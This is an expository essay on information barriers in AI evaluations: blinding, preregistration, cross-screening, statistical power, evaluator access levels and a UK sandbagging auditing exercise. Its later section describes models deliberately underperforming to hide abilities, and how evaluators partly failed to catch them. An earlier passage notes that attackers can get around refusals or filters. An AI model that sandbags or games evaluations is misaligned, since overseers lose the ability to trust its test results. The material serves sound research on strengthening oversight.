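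The studies of physics and medicine do not directly compare analysts who can see the result with analysts who cannot. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect of blinding data analysts in clinical trials remains uncertain. The closest experiment, from psychology, compares two barriers with each other.

In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023), 120 teams analysed the same data, from 10,535 people in 24 countries, to find out whether religious people report greater well-being. The organisers assigned the teams to two conditions, at random except for a few teams that merged. Sixty-one teams wrote their analysis plans before seeing any data. The other 59 wrote their analysis on an altered copy of the data, a method known as analysis blinding. All the teams then ran their analyses on the real data.

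In *To Believe or Not to Believe* (Hoogeveen, 2022), the organisers altered the copy of the data by shuffling the well-being scores among people in the same country. This destroyed any link between a person's religiosity and well-being but kept each country's average. The teams could still see missing answers, strange values and the spread of each measure.

Of the 59 teams with the altered data, 10 (17%) reported departing from their plans, compared with 24 of the 61 teams that had preregistered (39%). The largest difference was in the rules for excluding people from the analysis, which 10 preregistering teams and one blinded team changed. The Bayes factor was 71, meaning the data were 71 times more probable if blinding reduced departures than if it made no difference. Hoogeveen's earlier version of the analysis gave 11, which is also strong evidence.

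Blinded teams spent 33 hours on average and preregistering teams 24, although the organisers had expected blinding to save time because the teams would have working code before they received the real data. The extra time went into the first stage, which took blinded teams 19 hours and preregistering teams 9. According to the published summary, the two methods took about the same time, with a Bayes factor of 13, but that figure only tests equal time against blinding being faster. When the researchers tested equal time against blinding being slower, the result was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.5. Blinding may well take longer, and in this project the organisers had already altered the data for the teams.

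The experiment did not measure accuracy. Nobody knew the true answer or scored the quality of the analyses. The organisers also deliberately left out a group of teams that would choose their methods after seeing the real result, because they wanted a trustworthy answer to the question about religion. The experiment therefore cannot show how many false findings either barrier prevented.

It does suggest that people write more workable plans when they can see what the data look like. A team in two-team cross-screening also has this advantage, since it explores real data from the other partition. An AI evaluator who had never seen a model's output might not foresee garbled answers or tasks that time out, and would have to decide how to handle them after she knew the results. A team that had met these problems in its own partition could include rules for them in its plan.

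### Whether outsiders can tell that somebody was blinded

Fewer late changes also give outsiders more reason to believe a finding, if they can compare the plan with the final analysis. In the religion project, the organisers released the real data only after saving a copy of each plan that the team could not edit. Large physics collaborations can require analysts to get approval from a wider group before they look at the answer. In both cases, someone other than the analyst can confirm the order of events.

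Readers of medical trials often have less information. Moustgaard and colleagues could not tell who was blinded in 95 of their 1,153 trials. They wrote to the researchers behind 54 of these and received 28 replies, which left 67 unclear. For many other trials, they had to infer who was blinded from phrases such as "double blind", which different researchers use for different groups of people. They had hoped to repeat the analysis using only trials with definite information, but there were too few. If specialists reading the full reports cannot tell who knew what, the word "blind" gives an ordinary reader little reason to believe a result.

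### Whether readers believe such findings more

Preregistration is the barrier with some evidence about its effect on trust. In a survey by Alister and colleagues, researchers said they would be more confident in a finding if the study had used open practices such as preregistration. In *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020) tested with 209 academics whether preregistration increased trust in a study's reported results, and whether it mattered that the reader knew the researcher. They expected preregistration to increase trust, but their evidence was ambiguous. People may approve of a safeguard but give it little weight when judging a particular study.

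With cross-screening, readers must also believe that two groups did not talk. That claim might persuade people less, because they cannot check it, or more, because two separate teams sound impressive. Field and colleagues' experiment does not settle which effect occurs.

Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, argue that blinding can prevent disputes when one group of scientists replicates another's work. If the replicators decide which data to exclude before seeing the effect, the original researchers have less reason to suspect manipulation. The argument is plausible, and they show how to blind the data in three replications, but they do not measure whether anyone's suspicions changed.

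Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which regulators, customers or members of the public read the same AI safety finding with and without an information barrier and rated how much they believed it. The FrontierMath dispute showed that people can lose confidence in a result when they learn that a developer had access to the questions. But they might not have noticed or cared about a properly hidden test set beforehand.

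In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give regulators one of several versions of a report on a model, identical except for the account of who had seen which data. One version might describe no barrier, another might claim one without evidence, and a third might include logs and sealed plans that the regulators could inspect. The researchers would then ask the regulators how likely the finding was to hold up and whether they would approve the model's release. If a claimed barrier raised trust as much as a documented one, companies could gain by announcing barriers they had not kept.

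### Which results carry over to AI tests

*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on how researchers judge animal behaviour, lists conditions that make observations prone to bias, including a vaguely defined measure, a subject that is hard to observe, a need for subjective judgement, and an observer with an interest in the result. All of these may apply when a developer's employee reads long transcripts for signs of "deception", but perhaps only the interest in the result applies when an employee checks whether an agent deleted a particular file.

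| Task in an AI evaluation | What the evaluator could hide | Closest evidence | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person judges transcripts | Which model or version produced them | Medical trials with two assessors | Fairly well, especially if the person has a stake in the result |
| A language model judges transcripts | The same | No close match | Unknown |
| Software checks for a fixed answer or event | The same | Medical outcomes such as death | Blinding should add little |
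| A person chooses thresholds, exclusions and tests | Results in the certifying data | Blind analysis in physics, and the religion project | The mechanism carries over, but nobody has measured the size of the benefit |

Language models now do much of the grading, and the medical evidence may not apply to them. A grading model has no career that depends on the result, but its instructions or the transcript may reveal which company made the model being tested, and this could affect its judgement. Evaluators can check this by copying the design of the medical trials and comparing the model's grades for the same transcripts with and without names and version numbers. Human graders could do the same with a smaller sample. Removing the labels may not blind the grader, however, if one version writes noticeably longer answers and the grader has learned to recognise them.

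Automatic scoring removes the risk of a generous grader, but the planner still has to choose the scoring rules, such as how to count answers that score exactly at the threshold. The software will apply a rule even if someone picked it because of its result. Hiding the certifying data from whoever chooses the rules could therefore still prevent a false finding, although hiding a model's name from the software would achieve nothing.

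The physicists' blinding methods best suit tests that software can score. Klein and Roodman note that none of the techniques they describe works when people must inspect events one at a time to decide which ones count. An evaluator who uses software to score a million answers can hide the final number until she has settled every rule. But if she has to read 200 transcripts to decide what counts as a failure, she has seen the result by the time she finishes, so she needs a separate set of transcripts to develop her definition.

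Human uplift trials have another problem: participants know whether they have access to an AI model. Wang and colleagues found that when patients knew which treatment they had, trials probably greatly overestimated its benefits on outcomes that patients reported themselves (a ratio of 0.36, with moderate certainty). This is a reason to distrust participants' own estimates of how much the AI helped them, and to have their work graded by someone who doesn't know which group they were in.

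AI evaluators could also run an experiment on planners that the other fields lack, because they can create data for which they know the truth. They could take answers from a single version of a model, randomly label half of them "old" and half "new", and ask many teams to report how the versions differ. Every difference a team reported would be false. Some teams would see all the data before choosing their tests, and others would explore one partition and plan the tests for another. Comparing how often the two groups reported a difference would measure how many false findings the barrier prevents.

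## What the barrier costs in data, and methods that hide less

A barrier that prevents false findings can also make researchers miss real effects. In two-team cross-screening, every final test runs on only part of the data, because a team used the rest to choose the test. Other methods use more of the data in the final test but usually give researchers less freedom to explore.

### The price for one real effect

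Suppose an old version of a model gives harmful answers to 10% of a certain kind of request, and a new version to 15%. An evaluator sends about 780 requests to each version. She then calculates a z-score by dividing the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which measures how much the difference typically varies by chance. Across repeated tests, the z-score would average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.

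She uses a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise. At the 0.05 level, it rejects the null hypothesis when the z-score is above 1.645. Let Φ(x) be the chance that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The power on all the data is then

Φ(3.0 − 1.645) = Φ(1.355) ≈ 0.91.

If she splits the data at random into two halves, the standard error in each half is √2 times as large, so the expected z-score falls to 3.0/√2, or about 2.12. Cross-screening also gives each half only 0.025 of the error rate, which raises the cut-off to 1.960. The power in each half is

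Φ(2.12 − 1.96) = Φ(0.16) ≈ 0.564.

Because the halves are independent, there is about an 81% chance that at least one rejects (1 − (1 − 0.564)²) and about a 32% chance that both do (0.564²).

If both teams plan to test this effect, there is an 81% chance that at least one will detect it, compared with 91% for one analyst who tests it on all the data. Both teams will detect it, and so call it replicable, only about a third of the time, even though it is equally large in both halves. They would need about 38% more requests for a 91% chance that at least one team detects it, and about three times the original number for a 91% chance that both do.

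Replication lowers the evaluator's chance of success partly because the teams choose the claim. If she fixes one claim beforehand and will make it only if both halves agree, she can test each half at the full 0.05 level, like the certifier with a single certificate. Her chance of success then rises from 32% to 47%.

### Twenty hypotheses

Now suppose she studies 20 kinds of request, with 780 of each per version, and only one kind has become worse. If she tests all 20 and wants replication, a Bonferroni correction sets the significance threshold at 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and the effect must meet it in both halves of the data. The z cut-off is 2.807, so the power in each half is Φ(2.12 − 2.81), or about 25%, and the chance of passing in both is only about 6%.

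Screening can raise this chance a great deal. At best, each half forwards only the real effect to the other, which leaves one test in each direction at 0.025 and returns the chance of replication to 32%. If each half instead forwards every result with a p-value below 0.025, at least one of the 19 other kinds will also get through about 38% of the time in each direction, assuming the tests are independent. The real effect must then share the 0.025 with whatever else gets through. Allowing for this lowers the chance of replication to about 27%, still more than four times the chance with the full list.

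Screening does worse than testing the full list for a claim that the effect exists in at least one half. A plan that tests all 20 kinds on all the data, at a significance level of 0.0025 each, detects the effect 58% of the time. Under the screening rule, the effect is tested in one half only if it passes in the other, so even one rejection requires good results in both halves, which happens at most 32% of the time.

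| Hypotheses | Design | Level for the real effect | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One test on all the data | 0.05 | 91% |
| 1 | Cross-screening, at least one half rejects | 0.025 | 81% |
| 1 | One preset claim, both halves must reject | 0.05 | 47% |
| 1 | Cross-screening, both halves reject | 0.025 | 32% |
| 20 | Full list on all the data | 0.0025 | 58% |
| 20 | Full list, both halves must reject | 0.0025 | 6% |
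| 20 | Screening forwards only the real effect, both halves reject | 0.025 | 32% |

### What the simulations found

Before exploring the outcomes in the Wisconsin data, Roy and colleagues simulated 16 outcomes in two groups, with every real effect present in both. The simulations compared automated rules, so they do not measure what human teams would add.

They also varied the allowance for hidden bias, which statisticians write as Γ (gamma). A Γ of 1 means no hidden bias, and Team B's allowance of 20% is a Γ of 1.2. At that level, a woman's chance of being the one in her pair with the unwanted pregnancy could be as high as 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, instead of 50%. The test uses the highest p-value that any bias up to that limit could produce.

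With one replicable effect and Γ at 1.2, screening had nearly 50 percentage points more power than Holm's method applied to the larger of each outcome's two p-values. The allowance for bias probably contributed to this gain. It makes small p-values rare among outcomes with no effect, so few of those outcomes pass the screen and take a share of the error rate. Zhao and colleagues say that such an allowance contains "an enormous correction for multiple testing".

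Strict screening worked less well as the number of real effects grew. It was then better to forward the near misses too, with a smaller share of the error rate. This gives reason to hope that a team could use its judgement about when to do so, since it is hard to write a rule for detecting when there are many real effects.

The version of Holm's method that did best for global nulls uses combined p-values, which merge the evidence from both groups before testing. If an outcome has a p-value of 0.04 in each group, neither is below a limit of 0.025, but the combined p-value is about 0.012, or 0.024 after doubling to allow for effects in either direction.

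These results are less encouraging for controlled AI tests than for studies like the one in Wisconsin. An evaluator who sends the same requests to both versions, or assigns requests at random, doesn't need to allow for hidden bias in who got which version, so Γ can be set to 1. Zhao and colleagues expect cross-screening to do poorly when Γ is close to 1 and there are ten hypotheses or fewer. They think it can do much better when there are 100 or more hypotheses and Γ is at least 1.25. Logs from customers who chose their own version of a model are closer to this second case.

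### Exploring a smaller share

Economists who run field experiments face a similar trade-off, because adding a participant costs them much more than adding a survey question. *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries* (Anderson and Magruder, 2017) compares a preregistered plan that uses all the data with a one-way split, in which researchers explore one part of the data and test on the rest. With 20 hypotheses and an expected t-statistic of 2.5 (almost the same as a z-score in a large sample), the preregistered plan had about 2.2 times the power of an even split.

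The t-statistic of 3.0 in the example above is roughly typical, though a little high. Anderson and Magruder found a median of 2.6 for the main result in 61 papers on field experiments, and they expect published results to overstate what a new study will find.

A one-way split need not lose so much power. Testing only in the direction that the exploration suggested raised its power by about 34%. Exploring less of the data also helped. In simulations across many settings, researchers who explored 15% of the data and then tested almost every hypothesis averaged 92% of the preregistered plan's power.

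However, 15% of the data is too little to show researchers which hypotheses to drop, so it is best to keep nearly all of them. An effect with an expected z-score of 3.0 on all the data has an expected z-score of only about 1.2 on 15% of it, while the largest of 19 z-scores produced by chance averages about 1.8. Even a full data set may not be enough to pick out a small effect. Zhao and colleagues imagine 100 outcomes with 100 observations each, where only one outcome has a real effect. That outcome ranks first only half the time if the effect is a quarter of a standard deviation, but 99% of the time if it is half a standard deviation.

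Anderson and Magruder prefer a hybrid when some hypotheses matter more than others or seem more likely to be right. Researchers preregister those hypotheses and test them on all the data. They also explore about 35% of the data for further hypotheses and test the ones with a t-statistic above roughly 1.6 on the remaining 65%. They apply one correction for multiple testing across both groups of tests. An AI evaluator could preregister the hazards she fears most and use the split to search for unexpected ones.

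Someone has to keep the researchers away from the remaining data until they file their plan. Anderson and Magruder suggest writing this into the contract of the firm that collects the data. In an AI evaluation, a company that hosts a model or the owner of a private benchmark could withhold the data.

### Planning every test in advance

With a preregistered plan, researchers can use all the data and the full 5% error rate. They can explore the data afterwards, but the plan's protection does not cover what they find. For one preset question, preregistration is the most powerful of the methods compared here.

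Each test added to the list makes the threshold stricter for the others, and an effect that nobody thought of gets no test. Anderson and Magruder found a median of 128 tests per plan in a sample of plans that economists had registered. With that many tests, the power to detect the real effect in the example would fall to about 36%.

When the data already exist, researchers also find it hard to show that they wrote their plan before seeing the results. Fisher (2020), in *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping*, points out that when many researchers share a data set, published analyses may influence even a fully specified plan. Anyone who preregisters a test on a popular AI benchmark has probably read how other models did on it.

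Correcting for a whole list has another weakness when the evaluator reports the size of the largest effect. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a contest in which one candidate had a true value of 4 and the rest had 0, and calculated a 90% confidence interval for whichever came first, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates. The interval contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when chance had put the wrong candidate first. An evaluator who picked the wrong hazard as the worst in this way would also be too confident about how bad it was. An interval calculated from data that played no part in the choice would have 90% coverage whether or not the right candidate came first.

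### Hiding only the answers

A weaker barrier lets planners see everything about the test data except the outcomes. Many statisticians recommend this for observational studies because it lets researchers check that the groups they compare are similar. Fisher shows that a planner who wants a particular result can get around this barrier.

Suppose each version of a model answers different requests, and by chance the new version gets more of the long, difficult ones. A planner who knows that long requests cause failures could propose leaving them out. The proposal sounds reasonable, but even without seeing any answers, she can predict that it will make the new version look better. Fisher's simulations compared such a planner with one who could see the outcomes. When the first planner had to learn what predicted the outcomes from a separate data set of at least 100 people, the ratio of her bias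 to the other planner's was roughly equal to, or larger than, the share of the variation in outcomes explained by the characteristics she could see. If those characteristics explained half the variation, she could produce at least about half as much bias as the other planner.

This matters for isolated teams because a team that explores one partition learns what predicts failure in the other. If the team can also see which version received which request in the test data, hiding the answers may not be enough. Sending every request to both versions removes the chance imbalance that the planner exploited, and hiding the version labels until the plans are final would also help. Fisher adds that this kind of bias seems to require bad intent or self-interest, whereas an honest analyst who can see the outcomes may bias the analysis by accident.

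### Testing with the data that suggested the test

An ordinary split discards more information than necessary. The planning data influenced the choice of hypothesis, but they also contain evidence that did not affect that choice. Data carving uses this leftover evidence in the final test.

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, explain the idea with a simple case. Suppose an evaluator tests a category only if its z-score is above 1 or below −1. With the usual cut-off of 1.96, she will falsely reject 16% of the true null hypotheses she tests, because she tests only fairly large results. Raising the cut-off to 2.41 brings this rate back to 5%. The new cut-off accounts for the result having been large enough to test, and everything else about the result still counts as evidence.

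In data carving, the evaluator chooses hypotheses from one part of the data and tests them on all of it, with a similar correction. Fithian and colleagues simulated a data set with 100 observations and 200 possible explanatory variables, seven of which had real effects. An algorithm chose variables using 75 of the observations. In the runs where it chose all seven real ones, tests on the other 25 observations detected them 47% of the time, and carving detected them 97% of the time. When the algorithm used only 50 observations, tests on the other 50 did nearly as well as carving (93% against 99%), but the algorithm chose all seven variables in only 9% of runs, compared with 68% when it used 75.

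The correction depends on knowing which other results would have led to the same choice. That is possible when an algorithm makes the choice, but not when a person reads 200 transcripts and has a hunch. Ordinary splitting doesn't require this knowledge because it never reuses the planning data. Neufeld and colleagues add that carving can be hard to compute and that software for it isn't readily available. With carving, outsiders would also have to trust that nobody explored the data outside the recorded rule.

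Fisher offers another way to reuse explored data when estimating how a treatment affected the people who received it. The researcher explores part of the treated group, chooses a method for estimating how treated people would have done without the treatment, and applies that method to the rest of the data. The final estimate uses every outcome, and the exploration adds no bias. But the p-values may be wrong, so this approach does not replace one that limits false findings.

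Cheng and colleagues avoid a fixed split by revealing the data in stages. Suppose an evaluator wants to find a kind of request on which a model fails more than 1% of the time. She starts with all requests and no results. She removes a group, such as short requests, sees the results for that group only, and uses them to decide what to remove next. She may also use any machine-learning method or hunch to guide the removals. At any stage, she can use part of her 5% allowed chance of a false finding to test the remaining requests, whose results are still hidden. For pass-or-fail results, the 5% limit holds at any sample size if the requests are independent draws from one population. The method is designed to find one group with a high average, so it suits a search for weak spots better than a study of many different outcomes.

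### Questions put to hidden data

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which lets an analyst query held-out data many times without seeing them. The analyst works freely on a separate training set. To test an idea, she asks software for an average, such as a model's accuracy with a certain prompt, and the software calculates it on both sets. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, which tells the analyst little about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out figure with some random noise added.

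Suppose a prompt scores 80% on the training questions and 74% on the hidden ones, and the threshold is about three points. The analyst gets an answer near 74% and learns that she has tuned the prompt too closely to the training questions. Each such correction reveals something about the hidden data, so the software stops answering after a limited number of them.

This method would suit a public benchmark, where developers return with new models and prompts for years. It protects the accuracy of the averages but does not by itself supply valid p-values for a safety claim. The noise also makes it a poor choice for small data sets. Analysts cannot read the hidden transcripts, so they may miss a failure that doesn't show up in the averages. Outsiders have to trust whoever runs the software to keep the data hidden and count the questions correctly.

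### New test items

When new items are easy to produce, one team can explore the old data and test its plan on a fresh batch at the full 5% level. In the example with one real effect, a new batch of the original size would give 91% power. About 550 new requests per version (71% of the original number) would give the same 81% power as two isolated teams. The single team would also have twice as much data for planning as each of the two isolated teams.

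The choice therefore depends partly on price. If a second team costs more than 550 new requests and their answers, the evaluator should write the requests instead.

New items must still represent the population the claim covers. Writers who have read the first results may produce items that resemble the known failures. The evaluator can prevent this by using writers who have not seen the results, or by drawing new items at random from the same source.

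### What a second team adds

The table compares the main alternatives with two isolated teams.

| Method | Freedom to explore | What it protects | What outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistered plan on all the data | None before the tests | Every test in the plan | The authors had not seen the results |
| Automated cross-screening | Only what the preset rule allows | Every test in both partitions | The rule came before the data |
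| Data carving | Choices that follow a recorded rule | Each test, given that the rule chose it | Nobody explored outside the rule |
| Reusable holdout | Free on the training set, limited questions about the rest | The accuracy of averages | The software's operator |
| New test items | Complete on the old data | Every test on the new items | The items are new and the plan came first |
| Two isolated teams | Complete on one partition per team | Every test in both partitions | The teams did not communicate |

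A single team with a one-way split can also freely explore its part of the data, so exploration alone does not justify a second team. In the example with one effect, a team that explores 20% of the data and tests on the other 80% has 85% power. Two teams using the 20/20/60 split that Roy and colleagues suggest have about the same chance of at least one rejection. Each team's plan is tested on 80% of the data, but at half the allowed error rate, and the two final tests share most of their data.

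The second team adds more power when exploration needs a large share of the data. A team that explores half the data and tests on the other half has 68% power, compared with 81% for two teams that exchange halves. Exploration may need half the data when failures are rare, or when people must read many transcripts to understand what went wrong. A second team may also think of a hypothesis that the first one missed. A one-way split also cannot provide replication across two languages or two kinds of customer.

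However, replication needs a lot of data. For an 80% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis in both halves, the expected z-score on all the data has to be about 4.5, which would take more than twice as many requests as in the example. Missing answers can also shrink the partitions. Roy and colleagues had 325 Catholic and 383 non-Catholic pairs, but according to their protocol, only 93 and 80 of these had usable answers about alcohol in the 1992–93 survey.

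Two isolated teams are therefore worthwhile only in fairly unusual conditions. The data must be impossible or very expensive to replace, and each partition must be large enough to detect an effect that matters. The important hypotheses must also be too hard to list in advance or find with a preset rule. A large archive of agent logs from a withdrawn model could meet these conditions if its owner wanted to know what had gone wrong and whether it had happened in more than one setting. For a comparison of two available models on a known list of hazards, a preregistered plan or a new batch of requests would usually be cheaper and have more statistical power.

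## What evaluators lose when information is withheld from them

A barrier can deprive evaluators of knowledge as well as data. Many AI evaluators want developers to tell them more, because nobody has time to test everything a model might do. An evaluator who knows how the developer trained a model, what earlier testers found and how the model reasons can better choose what to test.

### The case for telling evaluators more

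When a model does not answer a question about how to make a toxin, it may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its reply. These cases can look the same from outside, but an attacker who gets around a refusal or a filter can obtain whatever information the model has. An evaluator could tell these cases apart by reading the model's reasoning, switching off the filter, or testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse.

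Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with more access miss fewer dangerous abilities, and also overstate fewer because they can rerun tests and have more context for the results. Details of the training data help them guess which dangerous subjects a model has learned. The developer's own test reports help them find what those tests missed.

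Deeper access can also make a test more precise. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 2,000 of them to estimate that figure to within two percentage points. If the developer lets her see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next word, she can calculate it from a single run. This works best for one-word answers, and she would still have to sample longer answers repeatedly.

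Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing a model only through its outputs to doing biology without a microscope. They argue that a model may behave differently in untested situations, and that evaluators who can inspect its internal activity may find a dangerous ability that their tests missed. Tlaie co-wrote both papers, so they don't independently support each other.

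The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, draws similar conclusions from its first year of testing. It wants a helpful-only version of each model, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune the model (train it further). It also wants regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff who have the most experience evaluating the model. These staff can explain which methods bring out the model's best performance and share the company's own results, which the institute can use to calibrate its tests.

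AI companies are more guarded about sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes its members' practice in a report on outside assessments. The information an assessor needs depends on her job. If she is repeating a company's test to check the result, she needs the exact prompts and scoring rules. If she is attacking the model's safeguards, a list of known weaknesses saves her from having to rediscover them. If she brings her own methods, she may need only a representative version of the model and its existing documentation. The Forum values the "fresh perspectives" of such outsiders, and recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. That advice protects against leaks, but it also suits companies that would rather not share trade secrets.

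### Access levels and the European code

Outside evaluators often get much less time and information than they want. Apollo Research and the UK institute had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is far less informative than the results themselves.

Charnock and colleagues wanted to give developers, evaluators and governments a precise way to describe how much access an evaluator had. They separated access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combined these into three levels.

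| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, the model's reasoning, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | Dangerous topics in the training data, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), statements about internal results | Minor updates, or models that pose little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Also tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal tests | Large jumps in ability |
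| AL3 | Also all internal activity, and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator chooses | Also a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third.

The levels are meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or methods more innovative than the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their own reading of the Code, which they acknowledge is open to interpretation, and they had only public information about what companies provide. They also warn that following best practice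 does not guarantee compliance.

They think companies can clearly provide AL2 today, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing safeguards, such as secure enclaves and non-disclosure agreements, can probably manage any that remain. The case for AL3 rests on research with downloadable models, because no outside evaluator had tried that depth of access on a proprietary one. They also did not compare evaluations of the same model at different access levels. Deeper access therefore plausibly makes findings more accurate, but by how much is unknown.

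The Code also contains barriers. A signatory may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission, and the Code mentions blinding as a way to stop human graders from labelling answers unfairly. The same set of rules can both grant access and impose barriers if they apply to different information.

### What two isolated teams may know

Two-team cross-screening requires little secrecy. Each team must know nothing about the results in the partition where its plan will run, but both teams can read the training records, study the system prompt and learn what earlier testers found on other requests. The proof still holds because a model's training history is a fixed fact about the model, and the limit on false findings applies to any model.

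Sharing the developer's internal results with a team is a problem only if they cover requests in the certifying data. A team that sees the developer's scores on those requests has seen a close copy of its own test results, so the developer should remove those scores from the report before sharing it.

Free access to the model creates a less obvious risk, because an AI evaluation team that also has the certifying prompts can run them and see the outcomes. Log-probabilities would make this even easier. In Wisconsin, only the outcomes had to stay hidden, because a team had no way to produce them itself. Here the prompts have to stay hidden too, or the team must use the model through a system that blocks them.

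The UK institute's practice shows that evaluators can ask developers for a great deal of information and still commit to a test plan in advance. Its staff write, review and approve their experiments, along with draft reports of the results, before they start work with a new model. They leave the final prompts open because they can tune them only after they have the model, and they use separate tasks for tuning and testing. The institute also wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and it does not want to reveal its full methods to them.

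Informing isolated teams does have one drawback. If both receive the same briefing, both may look where the developer pointed and miss the same thing. A developer who describes three weaknesses in detail may draw attention away from a fourth, even unintentionally. The limit on false findings would still hold, but agreement between the teams would be less convincing.

### The UK sandbagging exercise

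*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 exercise by the UK institute to test how well evaluators can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. A second team of the same size, acting as the evaluators, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

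The evaluators could not know which models were sandbagging or how the red team had trained them. The rules also forbade them to work out which original models the red team had started from, because they could then have compared the scores. Anyone who thought they had seen this information had to disclose it. A referee enforced the rules on both teams and judged the evaluators' predictions and arguments. The teams had already played a trial game of 40 person-hours, partly to look for gaps in the barriers.

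The duty to disclose is a sensible addition to any barrier because it requires people to report leaks so that they can be assessed. It still depends on people noticing that they have seen withheld information and admitting it.

In the first phase, the evaluators had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on a few worked solutions to test questions. This time they classified two of the five correctly.

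| Model | Truth | Evaluators' probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The evaluators corrected two mistakes but made a new one by dropping their justified suspicion of Oak. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. They probably exaggerated their confidence, since winning required at least 90% confidence for every sandbagger.

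The evaluators were equally blind in both phases, so the change in their score doesn't show how they would have done if someone had told them how the models were trained. They studied the same five models each time and received no feedback in between. In the second phase, they could train the models and had 80 more hours. With only one team and five models, the change in score is also an unreliable estimate of how much the extra access and time helped.

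The individual verdicts are more informative than the totals. Training helped the evaluators catch Cedar, whose scores rose sharply on several tests after it was trained on a single worked solution. They missed Oak partly because they ran out of time to train it on the hacking tasks where it was underperforming. Access to internal activity had not been enough in the first phase. It produced correct warnings about Cedar, but the evaluators did not trust them because they had also seen false alarms. Charnock and colleagues cite this exercise as evidence for white-box access (full access to a model's internals), though it is at least as strong evidence for fine-tuning, which they place in AL2.

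Withheld information would have helped the evaluators most clearly with Yew, an ordinary small model that the red team had made to look larger. The evaluators expected more from a model of its apparent size, so they found its mistakes suspicious. If they had known what it was, they could have cleared it immediately, but telling them would have given away the answer to the exercise. In a real evaluation, the developer could tell evaluators about a model's origins, but a developer with something to hide could lie, so evaluators benefit most from information they can check.

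After the exercise, the researchers lifted the blinding and investigated what the evaluators could have done better. They found that a worked solution to a hacking task would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, which they believe would have persuaded the evaluators. They also tried methods the evaluators had not used, and some looked promising. But Taylor and colleagues warn that succeeding when they already knew which models were sandbagging is not strong evidence that the evaluators could have won without knowing.

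The warning applies well beyond this exercise. A researcher who knows that Oak is guilty can choose her test after seeing the results, adjusting the method until it incriminates Oak, and may not try as hard to incriminate Yew.

Measuring how much accuracy evaluators lose when blinded would take a different experiment. Many teams would examine the same models with the same tools and the same amount of time, and a random half would also receive an accurate training history and earlier testers' findings. The researchers would then compare how many models each group classified correctly. No published experiment seems to have done this.

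### Telling evaluators in stages

Supporters of barriers have a good reply to much of this, which is that evaluators can have the information later. They can work blind at first, record a verdict, and only then learn what the developer and earlier testers know. In an AI evaluation, the procedure might be:

1. The team explores its own partition without the developer's account of the model. It records what it found and how confident it is in a log that it cannot edit.
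2. The developer discloses the training history, known weaknesses and internal results, leaving out anything about the certifying data.
3. The team investigates further and records each change of mind, with the reason.
4. It freezes its test plan, and somebody runs the plan on the certifying data.

This order lets readers see the team's opinion both before and after the disclosures. If the team moves from "no problem found" to "unsafe" after learning that the model trained on the test questions, readers can see why. If it moves from "unsafe" to "safe" after a conversation with the developer, they can ask what the developer said. The team can still use everything it has learned in the final plan, and the statistical guarantee holds because none of the disclosures concern the data on which the plan will run.

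Forensic scientists use a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner who studies a suspect's fingerprint first may start to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene, so she should examine the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) links the FBI's greater use of this approach to the bureau's false identification of a man named Mayfield. An official investigation had found that circular reasoning contributed to the error.

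An expanded version applies to other kinds of expert judgement. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), experts should see only information relevant to their task, beginning with the evidence itself. They should then take the rest in order, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. An evaluator investigating whether an AI agent misbehaved could start with a log of its actions, then read its reasoning, and finally read the developer's explanation.

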